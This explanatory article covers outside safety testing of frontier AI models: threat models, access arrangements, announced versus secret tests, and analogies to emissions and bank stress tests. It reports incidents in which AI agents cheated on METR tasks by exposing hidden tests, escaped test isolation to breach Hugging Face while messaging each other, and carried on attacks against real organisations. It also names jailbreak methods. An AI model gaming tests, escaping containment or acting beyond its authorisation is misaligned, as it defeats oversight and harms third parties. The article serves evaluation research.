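# How developers and outside evaluators prepare for AI safety tests: threat models, access and unequal information

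## What happens in an outside test of an AI model?

An outside test of an AI model, or third-party evaluation, is done by people who do not work for the company that built the model. Most of these tests are of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. Many take place shortly before release, while the developer can still change the model, add protections or hold it back. The developer also tests the model. Outsiders check the developer's claims, and some know things an AI company may not, such as how a virology laboratory works or what a hostile state's hackers want.

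Information asymmetry, where one side of a test knows something relevant that the other does not, runs in both directions in AI testing. A developer knows how it trained the model, which protections surround it and what went wrong when its own staff used it. An evaluator knows which tasks it will set and how other companies' models performed on them. Much of the disagreement over what a given result is worth comes from these differences in knowledge.

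### What a test can ask

Suppose testers are worried that a model could be used to forge invoices. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually at its best, so it would check whether the model can produce an invoice that gets past an accounts department. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model stop the misuse they are meant to stop, so the testers would ask for a forged invoice outright, then pose as auditors, then request it a piece at a time. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody asks it for anything harmful. The testers would put the model in charge of a company's books, with a quarterly target to meet, and see whether it invents an invoice.

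Confusing a safeguard evaluation with a capability evaluation makes the results misleading. A refusal counts as a success when testing safeguards, but it gets in the way of testing capabilities because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. To measure underlying ability, OpenAI let cybersecurity and biology testers work with versions of GPT-5 both with and without protections, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

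A model's tendency to do something is harder to test than its ability to do it, because the tester has to invent a situation in which the tendency would appear. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as explaining that such tests use long simulated exchanges about difficult or high-stakes situations rather than ordinary use. Anthropic added that designing a scenario involves too many choices for any single team to explore them all.

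### Who takes part

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all gave outsiders access to unreleased models in 2026. Two government bodies do much of the official testing: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI argues in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from its first year, that state evaluators can build national-security knowledge into their tests that others do not have.

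Each independent research group has a speciality. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, is best known for measuring how long a task a model can finish on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its summer 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in Apollo's *Scheming research*, also covered strategic deception and sabotage. SecureBio, another non-profit, has a test of practical virology knowledge. Commercial testers include Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which works on hacking ability, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

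Unaffiliated researchers, in universities or working alone, mostly start testing a model after its release. They use it as any customer would, or download it if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Established evaluators sometimes work this way too. METR lists three reports from 2025 on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, all done without the companies' involvement.

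The need for access to models complicates outside evaluators' independence more than payment does. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but says that some decline and that no payment depends on the result. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though it does use the models for free. Even an evaluator that refuses a fee still needs access to the model. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that companies share their private models voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

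### One engagement from start to finish

METR (2026) published an unusually frank account of its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so the test is a good case to follow from the first conversation to the release.

The first step is to set the test's scope. METR decided to measure capability rather than alignment (whether a model's aims match those its developer intended) because it thought limited ability was still the more important constraint on a catastrophic loss of control. It would run Time Horizon 1.1, its suite of software tasks, and judge whether the model could fully automate AI research. At this stage, OpenAI had its own benchmark scores for the model and a record of incidents involving it, while METR had earlier models' results on the same suite. When a government does the testing, the developer may know even less about why a question matters. The UK AI Security Institute designs its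 evaluations around pathways to harm, and modelling those in detail often requires highly sensitive information about particular threat actors.

METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Such an agreement lets a developer speak more freely, but only the developer knows what it has left out. The evaluator can also withhold its tasks and scoring from the developer.

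OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, evidently one with its guardrails off. METR used both through an API, which let it send requests while the models stayed on OpenAI's computers. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI also provided written answers to a METR questionnaire and a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running models on programming work. The developer's advantage is largest at this step, because it knows about every version, log and internal result that it did not hand over.

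The version an evaluator tests matters because findings about an early one may not apply to the released product. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final launch candidates.

In preparing the test, the evaluator has the upper hand. It picks or writes the tasks, decides what a correct answer must contain, and collects baselines, the scores of people or of other models that give a number its meaning. The UK AI Security Institute combines several methods:

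- automated question sets, which a second AI model grades against rubrics that experts wrote;
- agent tasks, in which the model gets tools and must, for example, find a hidden "flag" inside a computer system;
- red-teaming, a search for failures by acting as an adversary would, with specialists at the keyboard;
- uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

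A test that the developer has never seen can be expensive. One client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that a single such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market. Evaluators can still benefit from the developer's knowledge of how to get good work out of its own model. OpenAI shared some of this knowledge with METR in a setup guide.

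How much testing then happens depends on the time available. The UK AI Security Institute described a scheme of escalating effort, which it still called an ideal. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks from start to report. If they suggest a worrying advance, testers spend another one to two weeks on hand-made attacks and some expert red-teaming. If the worry grows, several weeks of full expert red-teaming follow, perhaps with an uplift study. But some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get, often through one connection with a usage cap that they shared with other testers. A few days allow for the automated tests and not much else, and the institute had warned against making strong claims based on automated results alone.

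METR's own runs hit a different problem. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and the rate that METR detected was higher than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model's interim submissions carried code that exposed the hidden tests; in another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for this model depended almost entirely on what to do with the cheating:

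| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It had set out to learn what the model could do, but what the model tends to do affected the results, so capability and propensity are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. OpenAI and METR also each had part of the explanation for the cheating. OpenAI knew how it had trained the model, and METR knew its own prompts and task instructions. METR acknowledged that the wording of these can also affect how often a model cheats.

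The developer comments on the evaluator's report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions and did not soften its tone. At this stage, the company knows which sentences involve its confidential information, while the evaluator knows which of those sentences its argument needs.

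METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. Because its own measurement was in doubt, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and it openly acknowledged relying on the company's data.

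METR found the model's overt cheating and the incidents OpenAI had reported to it somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches and discloses such things would probably catch worse ones. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A model that hides its misbehaviour well can look well-behaved from outside, and METR thought no ordinary pre-release test could tell the difference without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

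The developer decides whether to release the model. Only the developer sees all the evidence, including other testers' findings and the results of its internal monitoring. An evaluator knows how much it trusts its own result, but it cannot dictate how much weight the developer gives that result. METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight, and the UK AI Security Institute considered the science too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe.

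### Tests, reviews and expert probing

Not every outside engagement looks like METR's. OpenAI sorts its own into three forms, and who holds the relevant knowledge differs between them.

In an independent evaluation, outsiders use their own methods and reach their own conclusions. Independent evaluations of GPT-5 covered long autonomous work, scheming and deception, planning laboratory experiments, and offensive hacking. OpenAI shared some of its results in advance to show where the model had improved. Where necessary, it also agreed to keep no record of the data exchanged with the model, which helps evaluators keep their questions private.

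In a methodology review, the developer instead runs the experiment itself and outsiders judge its methods. OpenAI used this format for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Anyone can retrain such a model, so OpenAI retrained it for harmful tasks to see whether a malicious actor could make it dangerously capable in biology or hacking. Over several weeks, reviewers received records of the runs and details of the method. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. It said it chose this format because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for such experiments. That is plausible, but reviewers see only the runs the developer made, so they will have trouble noticing any it overlooked.

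In the remaining form, subject-matter experts probe the model, drawing on their knowledge of real work. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The experts worked from beginning to end through biological scenarios they had devised, then scored how useful the model's help would be to someone like themselves and to a novice. OpenAI doesn't call this red-teaming, a term it reserves for stress tests of particular safeguards. It also counts its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately from all three forms.

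### From informal pilots to desks inside the company

Outside testing of this kind began informally. In early 2023 METR, then a team within the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and Claude for Anthropic. It had access to several early versions of GPT-4, but it could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks) and did not have access to the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote in the model's documentation that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and access to the released version. METR objected when people began to call these exercises audits. It described them as research collaborations or pilots of what an audit might involve, because all of the work was under non-disclosure agreements, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect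 release decisions. The next model report on METR's list dates from August 2024.

By autumn 2026 evaluators were examining companies as well as models. METR had reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for the first review in October 2025. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. This gave METR a view across the four rivals that none of them had. In August two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit reported on how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) counted six days that they had spent on site.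 In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors on 16 November. They include a team of six from Apollo Research that will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

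## What does a threat model settle, and what does it leave out?

A threat model is a statement of who might cause which harm, with what skills, knowledge and resources, and what would count as success. Testers need one to interpret their results. An AI model that answers most questions in a biology test correctly could be dangerous or a good study aid, depending on who might use its answers and for what purpose.

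Suppose the worry is that a novice could use a chatbot to help make a biological weapon. Testers might fill in the six parts of the threat model like this:

- Actor: one person working alone, with no ties to a government or a laboratory.
- Goal: to make something that could kill many people.
- Skill: school biology and no laboratory training.
- Resources: modest savings, several months and an ordinary subscription to the chatbot.
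- Knowledge of the defences: whatever anyone can read online about getting round a chatbot's refusals.
- Success criterion: with the chatbot's help, the person gets through a difficult step that internet search alone would not have got them through.

### From a threat model to a test

Nobody can run the real project as an experiment, so testers measure something harmless instead. They start with what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, calls a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify the abilities the project depends on, and the testers concentrate on those a novice would lack. They then choose a substitute task that requires the same abilities, such as written questions about laboratory protocols or a harmless practical exercise.

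The result also needs a comparison. In an uplift study, one group of novices attempts the exercise with the model and another with internet search. The AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called, wanted such studies to estimate a model's counterfactual impact, meaning how much more bad actors could do with it than without it. Since this is a capability evaluation, the testers would use a helpful-only model. Before they see any results, they decide how large a difference between the groups would oblige the developer to act, and the model passes if the difference is smaller than that.

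A safeguard evaluation can start from the same novice, but it measures how much work it takes to get the forbidden help out of the finished product. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, show how to turn that measurement into a claim about risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their example, a hypothetical developer has red-teamers estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then puts the estimate into a quantitative model of uplift. The estimate means little without the threat model, because twenty hours of frustrating work might put off a casual novice but barely slow a determined professional.

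Each step in turning a threat model into a test can go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside reviewers to look for several faults. Questions about pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Tests may also cover facts but not planning over several steps, assume a single level of user skill, or be too easy or too hard to show when a model becomes dangerous.

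Changing one part of the threat model at a time shows how much depends on it:

| Change to the example | What the testers do | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| None | Novices attempt one difficult step, with the model or with internet search | The model adds little to what a novice could already find for that step |
| The novice becomes an expert | Trained biologists attempt a harmless problem that specialists find hard | The model adds little to what a specialist can already do |
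| One step becomes a whole project | Participants plan, carry out and correct a long harmless project | The model does not get people through the whole project, though it may still help with single steps |
| The user can download and retrain the model | Testers train away the refusals, then measure ability | The model lacks the ability itself, whatever protections it was sold with |
| The user knows how the defences work | Red-teamers study the defences before they attack | The protections hold without secrecy, at least against the attacks the team tried |

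A model that passes when the threat model assumes an expert may still fail when it assumes a novice. A model that clearly explains what every graduate student knows could help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all. Another model's advice might be too technical for a novice to follow but still save an expert months. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to score the help a model gives to each, as OpenAI's panel of biologists did for GPT-5.

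A longer task changes what safeguards have to catch. A filter that checks each message separately may block one openly harmful question but miss a harmful project that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces. Blocking the single question is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would stop the project. A fixed list of questions also cannot reproduce the way real attackers adjust to the defences they meet.

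### Who writes the threat model

Developers write much of their threat models into their safety frameworks, which set out which dangers they will test for and what they will do about them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework therefore settles which harms matter and when a test result requires action.

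A threat model leaves much for others to fill in. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations. So two evaluators could both test for "High" biological capability but use different novices, tasks and pass marks.

The choice of categories also affects which dangers a framework covers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* separated the company's tracked categories from "research categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests. The research categories included long-range autonomy, the undermining of safeguards, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. OpenAI left persuasion to its other policies. The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework applies only to specific, named dangers that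 OpenAI can measure. The objection is serious, because a danger that is hard to measure can still be large. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), Constantin reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, after its forthcoming model Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking.

An outside evaluator can write its own threat model or fill in the parts that the developer's framework leaves open. If a government evaluator relies on secret information about a hostile group, the developer may have to accept a threat model whose basis it cannot check.

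Governments can also publish lists and guidance. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess if they sign it: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The last overlaps with the persuasion risks that OpenAI had moved out of its own framework, so an outside list can keep a risk under consideration after a company has dropped it. In the United States, the national standards agency, NIST, released *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) as a draft for public comment. It covers misuse, so it assumes that a person is the actor.

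### Making the developer state its claim

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for connecting a developer's broad promises to evidence. In the first step, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve. This requirement can come from an existing policy. For example, if a policy forbids users from seeking help with biological weapons, the corresponding requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from getting such help.

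The developer then lists its safeguards. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards working over time. Next it gathers evidence, which may include red-teaming, tests on existing sets of harmful requests and automated attacks. AISI recommends that third parties either collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected. The developer also plans regular reassessment, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (ways around a model's refusals). Finally, it explains in writing why the evidence and the reassessment plan together meet the requirement. Ideally, outsiders can criticise this explanation and the public can read a redacted version.

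The developer writes the standard by which others will judge it, which is a weakness. AISI calls it "valuable" to name the threat actors and assumptions alongside each requirement, but it would be better to make this compulsory. A developer that claims to prevent help with biological weapons could mean help for a curious teenager or for a trained microbiologist, and if it hasn't said which, it can choose after seeing the results. The principles also don't cover protecting the model from theft, and a thief who takes the weights can remove many of the safeguards the developer tested.

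### Harm before release

A test just before release suits a threat model in which the danger comes from customers. METR compares such tests to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, products that mainly endanger their users. It argues that powerful AI is different because a company can put the public at risk just by possessing a model or using it internally. Someone could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue unintended aims during training or internal research, for example by sabotaging that research or copying itself to outside computers. A test before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late for harm that has already happened inside the company.

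METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast what their next model will be able to do before they train it. It also asks for better security for weights, monitoring of internal use, public disclosure of how companies manage these risks, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It considers training harder to reverse than internal use or public release, because a company can stop its staff from using a model or withdraw it from the public, but somebody can steal the weights as long as they exist.

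Even if METR's argument holds, a half-trained model may behave differently from the finished one, so a developer that tests early would have to repeat the tests as training went on. METR still considers testing before release necessary, and accepts that openness can sometimes weaken security.

OpenAI's 2025 framework already covered some of this through its "Critical" level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets the framework as "probably" also requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI uses a model with "High" hacking ability widely within the company. If a close reading leaves that requirement uncertain, an outside evaluator would struggle to hold OpenAI to it.

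In July 2026 Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, made the point more bluntly than METR in a post that Axios quoted: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He had a recent example, because OpenAI had disclosed the week before that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

### When the tests themselves caused harm

The tests that went wrong in 2026 measured hacking ability, and their threat models described a human attacker using the AI model as a tool. To run such a test safely, the testers also needed a second threat model, in which the AI agent was the actor and its resources included everything it could reach from the test environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each got part of this second threat model wrong.

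OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release. It had switched off the protections in customers' versions and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. The models reached the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to the test tasks.

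OpenAI had assumed that the environment was sealed, and the agents got out because it was not. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service that supplied them with software. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. OpenAI had considered unauthorised network traffic when it designed the environment, but it underestimated what the agents could do.

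Two other assumptions help explain why the agents looked for a way out and how they got so far. One was that agents could solve the tasks by the intended route. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The other was that the agents would work separately. OpenAI had set them independent tasks, but they used the shared service to leave each other messages, so a discovery made in one run could help an agent in another.

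Some of this was visible beforehand. By 26 May agents had used the same service to reach the internet during training, and an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, later published a 91-page analysis, but it did not cover those weeks. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

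The breach supports METR's argument about internal models. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to the prototype, which nobody planned to release, so a review tied to public release would not have covered it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six, grouped into three incidents, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment. Neither company knew the connection was open. The failed assumption was that both companies understood the test in the same way.

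The models therefore started with false information, and Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This is only partly convincing, because in all four runs of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into the difference, since these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison. It also thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the problem.

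UK AISI had deliberately left its internet connection open so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It did not expect them to act against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to deceive the volunteer maintainer of a piece of public software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting harm.

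AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It advises developers to reassess regularly to avoid this same mistake. Tasks that looked impossible contributed to the agents' behaviour, as they did at OpenAI. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, but AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

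### Updating the assumptions

OpenAI now sets safeguards separately for research, internal use and public release. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains frontier models without live internet access and no longer relies on isolation alone. It also has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the training environment or contact agents they should be kept separate from. In effect, OpenAI now tests for a threat that it had not modelled in July. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

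The evidence that the new protections work is mixed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had already studied that incident when it expanded the system. A real incident in September is more informative. Isolation failed again when a mistake in the network's configuration let a model in training reach the internet, but the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

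Tighter isolation also makes a test less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet. A model that does badly without internet access might do much better with it. AISI is building finer controls over which parts of the network an agent can reach, and will require its testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

### Fixed threat models and open-ended search

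Despite this record, dropping fixed threat models to search more freely for problems would make results harder to compare. People can compare the results of two AI models when both are tested with the same novice, task and pass mark. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards already makes comparison difficult, because assessors design their studies in different ways.

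A fixed threat model also makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result. If a company has claimed that its safeguards will stop an untrained user and one gets through, the safeguards have failed by the company's own standard, even if the evaluator kept the details of the test secret until it was over. After an open-ended search, by contrast, the developer can argue that whatever the evaluator found was never a realistic danger. A team with only a few days of access can also use the threat model to decide what to try first.

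In an open-ended assessment, the outside evaluator chooses its own methods. This might give it a better chance of noticing behavior that no list of hacking or biology questions would reveal, such as agents leaving each other messages. But if the evaluator finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret because there is no agreed list of what it looked for. How much the result means depends largely on who searched and how long they had.

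The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing the work according to risk. Outsiders may only need to confirm the developer's own tests when a model is far below any dangerous threshold, but they might also apply their own methods when it is closer to one. However, a developer can measure the distance to a threshold only for harms it has already listed. A model can be far below every threshold in the framework and still do something that nobody thought to include. It therefore makes sense to reserve time for open-ended search, including of the test environment, even when a model looks safe on every listed risk. UK AISI discovered its own incident because general security monitoring, which was not built to watch the evaluation, picked up unusual traffic. The monitoring caught the agents only after they had acted.

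## Should the test be announced in advance?

If a developer knows exactly what a test contains, it can prepare for those questions and neglect everything else. But without any information about the test, it may not know where to start, or may decide that preparing isn't worth the effort. Evaluators can partly avoid both problems by announcing some parts of a test and keeping others secret.

### Four levels of announcement

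An evaluator can announce the risk area, the threat model, the method or the exact test items. Take the earlier example of a novice who wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon:

| What the evaluator announces | In this example | How the developer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk area | The test will cover biological misuse | Move staff and money into biology |
| Threat model | The attacker has no laboratory training, an ordinary subscription and several months | Build protections that suit this attacker, such as monitoring across many conversations |
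| Method | Red-teamers get 40 hours each, and biologists score the answers they obtain | Rehearse under the same conditions and learn what the scorers reward |
| Exact items | The prompts that the testers will send | Block those prompts |

Developers can prepare more narrowly with each level down the table. A developer that knows only that the test covers biological misuse has to improve its protections against such misuse in general. If it knows the exact prompts, it can block only those prompts.

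The levels can overlap. Testers who say they will use a well-known public set of harmful requests reveal the items as well as the method. An evaluator that gives every new model the same tasks lets its regular clients know roughly what to expect, even if it publishes nothing.

How much advance notice matters depends on the kind of test. Announcing a safeguard evaluation does some good if it leads the developer to strengthen its protections. Preparation is less useful for a capability evaluation, because the evaluator wants to measure an ability as it stands, which is harder when benchmarks are contaminated (their questions have ended up in training data).

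### What five announced attacks can hide

Suppose there are 20 types of attack on a chatbot's safeguards, such as role-play, requests in rare languages and harmful projects split into small pieces. The developer has time to harden the model against five types, and the evaluator has time to test five. If the evaluator announces its five, the developer hardens the model against those. The model passes the test, but the other 15 types of attack still work.

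If the evaluator instead draws its five attack types at random from the 20 and keeps them secret, the model has only a 1 in 15,504 chance of facing exactly the five types that the developer has dealt with and so passing all five tests. On average, it will pass 25% of the tests, because the developer has dealt with five of the 20 types. The announced test gives a pass rate of 100% and no information about the other 15 types.

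The advantage of a secret draw shrinks as the developer does more work:

| Types the developer has hardened against | Chance of a clean pass in a random draw of five | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 1 in 15,504 | 3.75 |
| 10 of 20 | 1.6% | 2.5 |
| 15 of 20 | 19% | 1.25 |
| 19 of 20 | 75% | 0.25 |

A random draw is therefore likely to expose a model with many weaknesses but unlikely to find a single remaining one. If only one of the 20 types of attack still works, five secret tests will miss it three times out of four, but an attacker who tries all 20 will find it. More secrecy would not help, so the evaluator would have to run more tests.

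The calculation assumes that hardening against one type of attack does nothing against the others, which is probably too pessimistic. It also assumes that the evaluator's list is complete and that the evaluator picks from it at random. In practice, testers have favourite attacks, and a developer that has worked with them before might guess which ones they will use.

### When secrecy discourages preparation

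In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) set out conditions under which announcing a test works better, using speeding as an analogy. If the police have a few patrol cars for a long road and hide them, the chance of a fine may be so low that nobody slows down. If they announce which stretch they are watching, drivers will at least slow down there.

To apply the argument to an AI test, suppose the evaluator tests q of N possible items. The developer pays a penalty K for each tested item it fails, and preparing for an item costs c. If the items are secret, each has a q/N chance of appearing, so the average penalty for leaving one unprepared is qK/N, and the developer will prepare only if this is greater than c. If the evaluator announces the items, the developer knows they will appear, so it prepares for those q items as long as K is greater than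 c, and ignores the rest.

With N = 100, q = 10 and K = 50, each unprepared item costs the developer an average of 5 in penalties when the test is secret. If preparation costs 10 per item, preparing for all 100 would cost 1,000, while preparing for none would lead to expected penalties of 500, so the developer prepares for none. Announcing the test is better in this case because the developer then prepares for ten items. But if preparation costs only 3 per item, preparing for all 100 costs 300, which is less than the expected penalties. The developer then prepares for all 100 items if the test is secret, but for only ten if it is announced.

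With these numbers, secrecy works better when preparation costs less than 5 per item, and announcement works better between 5 and 50. Above 50, the developer would rather pay the penalty, even for an item it knows will be tested. Lazear concluded that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning difficult. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a small company with no biosecurity staff, which could do more with a short list of specific requirements than with a general warning. A large developer with a full safety team can prepare at lower cost, so secrecy should work better for it.

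Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI developers. One is the penalty, K, which could be close to zero because the developer itself decides whether to release its AI system. In that case, neither arrangement achieves much. A single serious failure might instead block a release, and the developer would then gain little from partial preparation. Even with 90 of the 100 items covered, it would still fail at least one of ten random tests about two times out of three. The model's prediction of no preparation at all is also too pessimistic, because developers have other reasons to prepare, including lawsuits, customers and their employees' concerns.

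A more serious difficulty is that partial preparation may help a chatbot less than it helps a pupil. A pupil who learns ten facts out of 100 can use those ten, but a chatbot that resists ten attacks out of 100 may be nearly as easy to misuse as before, because attackers can switch to one of the other 90. Announcing ten attacks in advance makes most sense if those ten account for most real misuse, or if likely attackers would give up after one or two attempts.

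The developer in Lazear's model also prepares honestly. But according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found that some teachers respond to higher stakes by changing pupils' answers or obtaining the exam beforehand. Higher penalties for failing the test increase the incentive to cheat as well as to prepare.

### Volkswagen and the known driving cycle

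Volkswagen knew exactly what its emissions test would involve. To certify a car for sale in the United States, testers ran it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published cycle that set the car's speed second by second. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing a "defeat device", software that recognised this test. According to the agency's notice, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

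Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy the year before by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They measured the same pollutant as the laboratory and applied the same legal limit, both of which were public, but Volkswagen could not program its cars for a route it did not know. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW in the same study mostly met it, so the standard was achievable.

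The case is strong evidence against using a single test that the product can recognise, but it doesn't justify keeping the emissions limit secret. A fixed test cycle was also useful because it let laboratories repeat each other's measurements and compare cars under the same conditions. The regulators could have kept it for comparison and added unannounced road tests.

Volkswagen could also behave well only during the test, an option that Lazear's model leaves out. An AI developer could do something similar by applying stricter filters to evaluators' accounts than to customers'. An AI model may also recognise a test without being programmed to, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Keeping test items secret helps less against this if the testers' prompts still look like a test.

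### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Bank stress tests are a better guide than the Volkswagen case to what happens when a company makes legal use of what it knows about a test, because Volkswagen broke the law. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, imagines a severe recession and estimates how much capital each large bank would lose. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before its depositors and lenders have to. The Fed uses 21 component models to project each bank's finances over nine quarters. The result helps set how much extra capital the bank must hold, so banks have a direct financial interest in how the test works.

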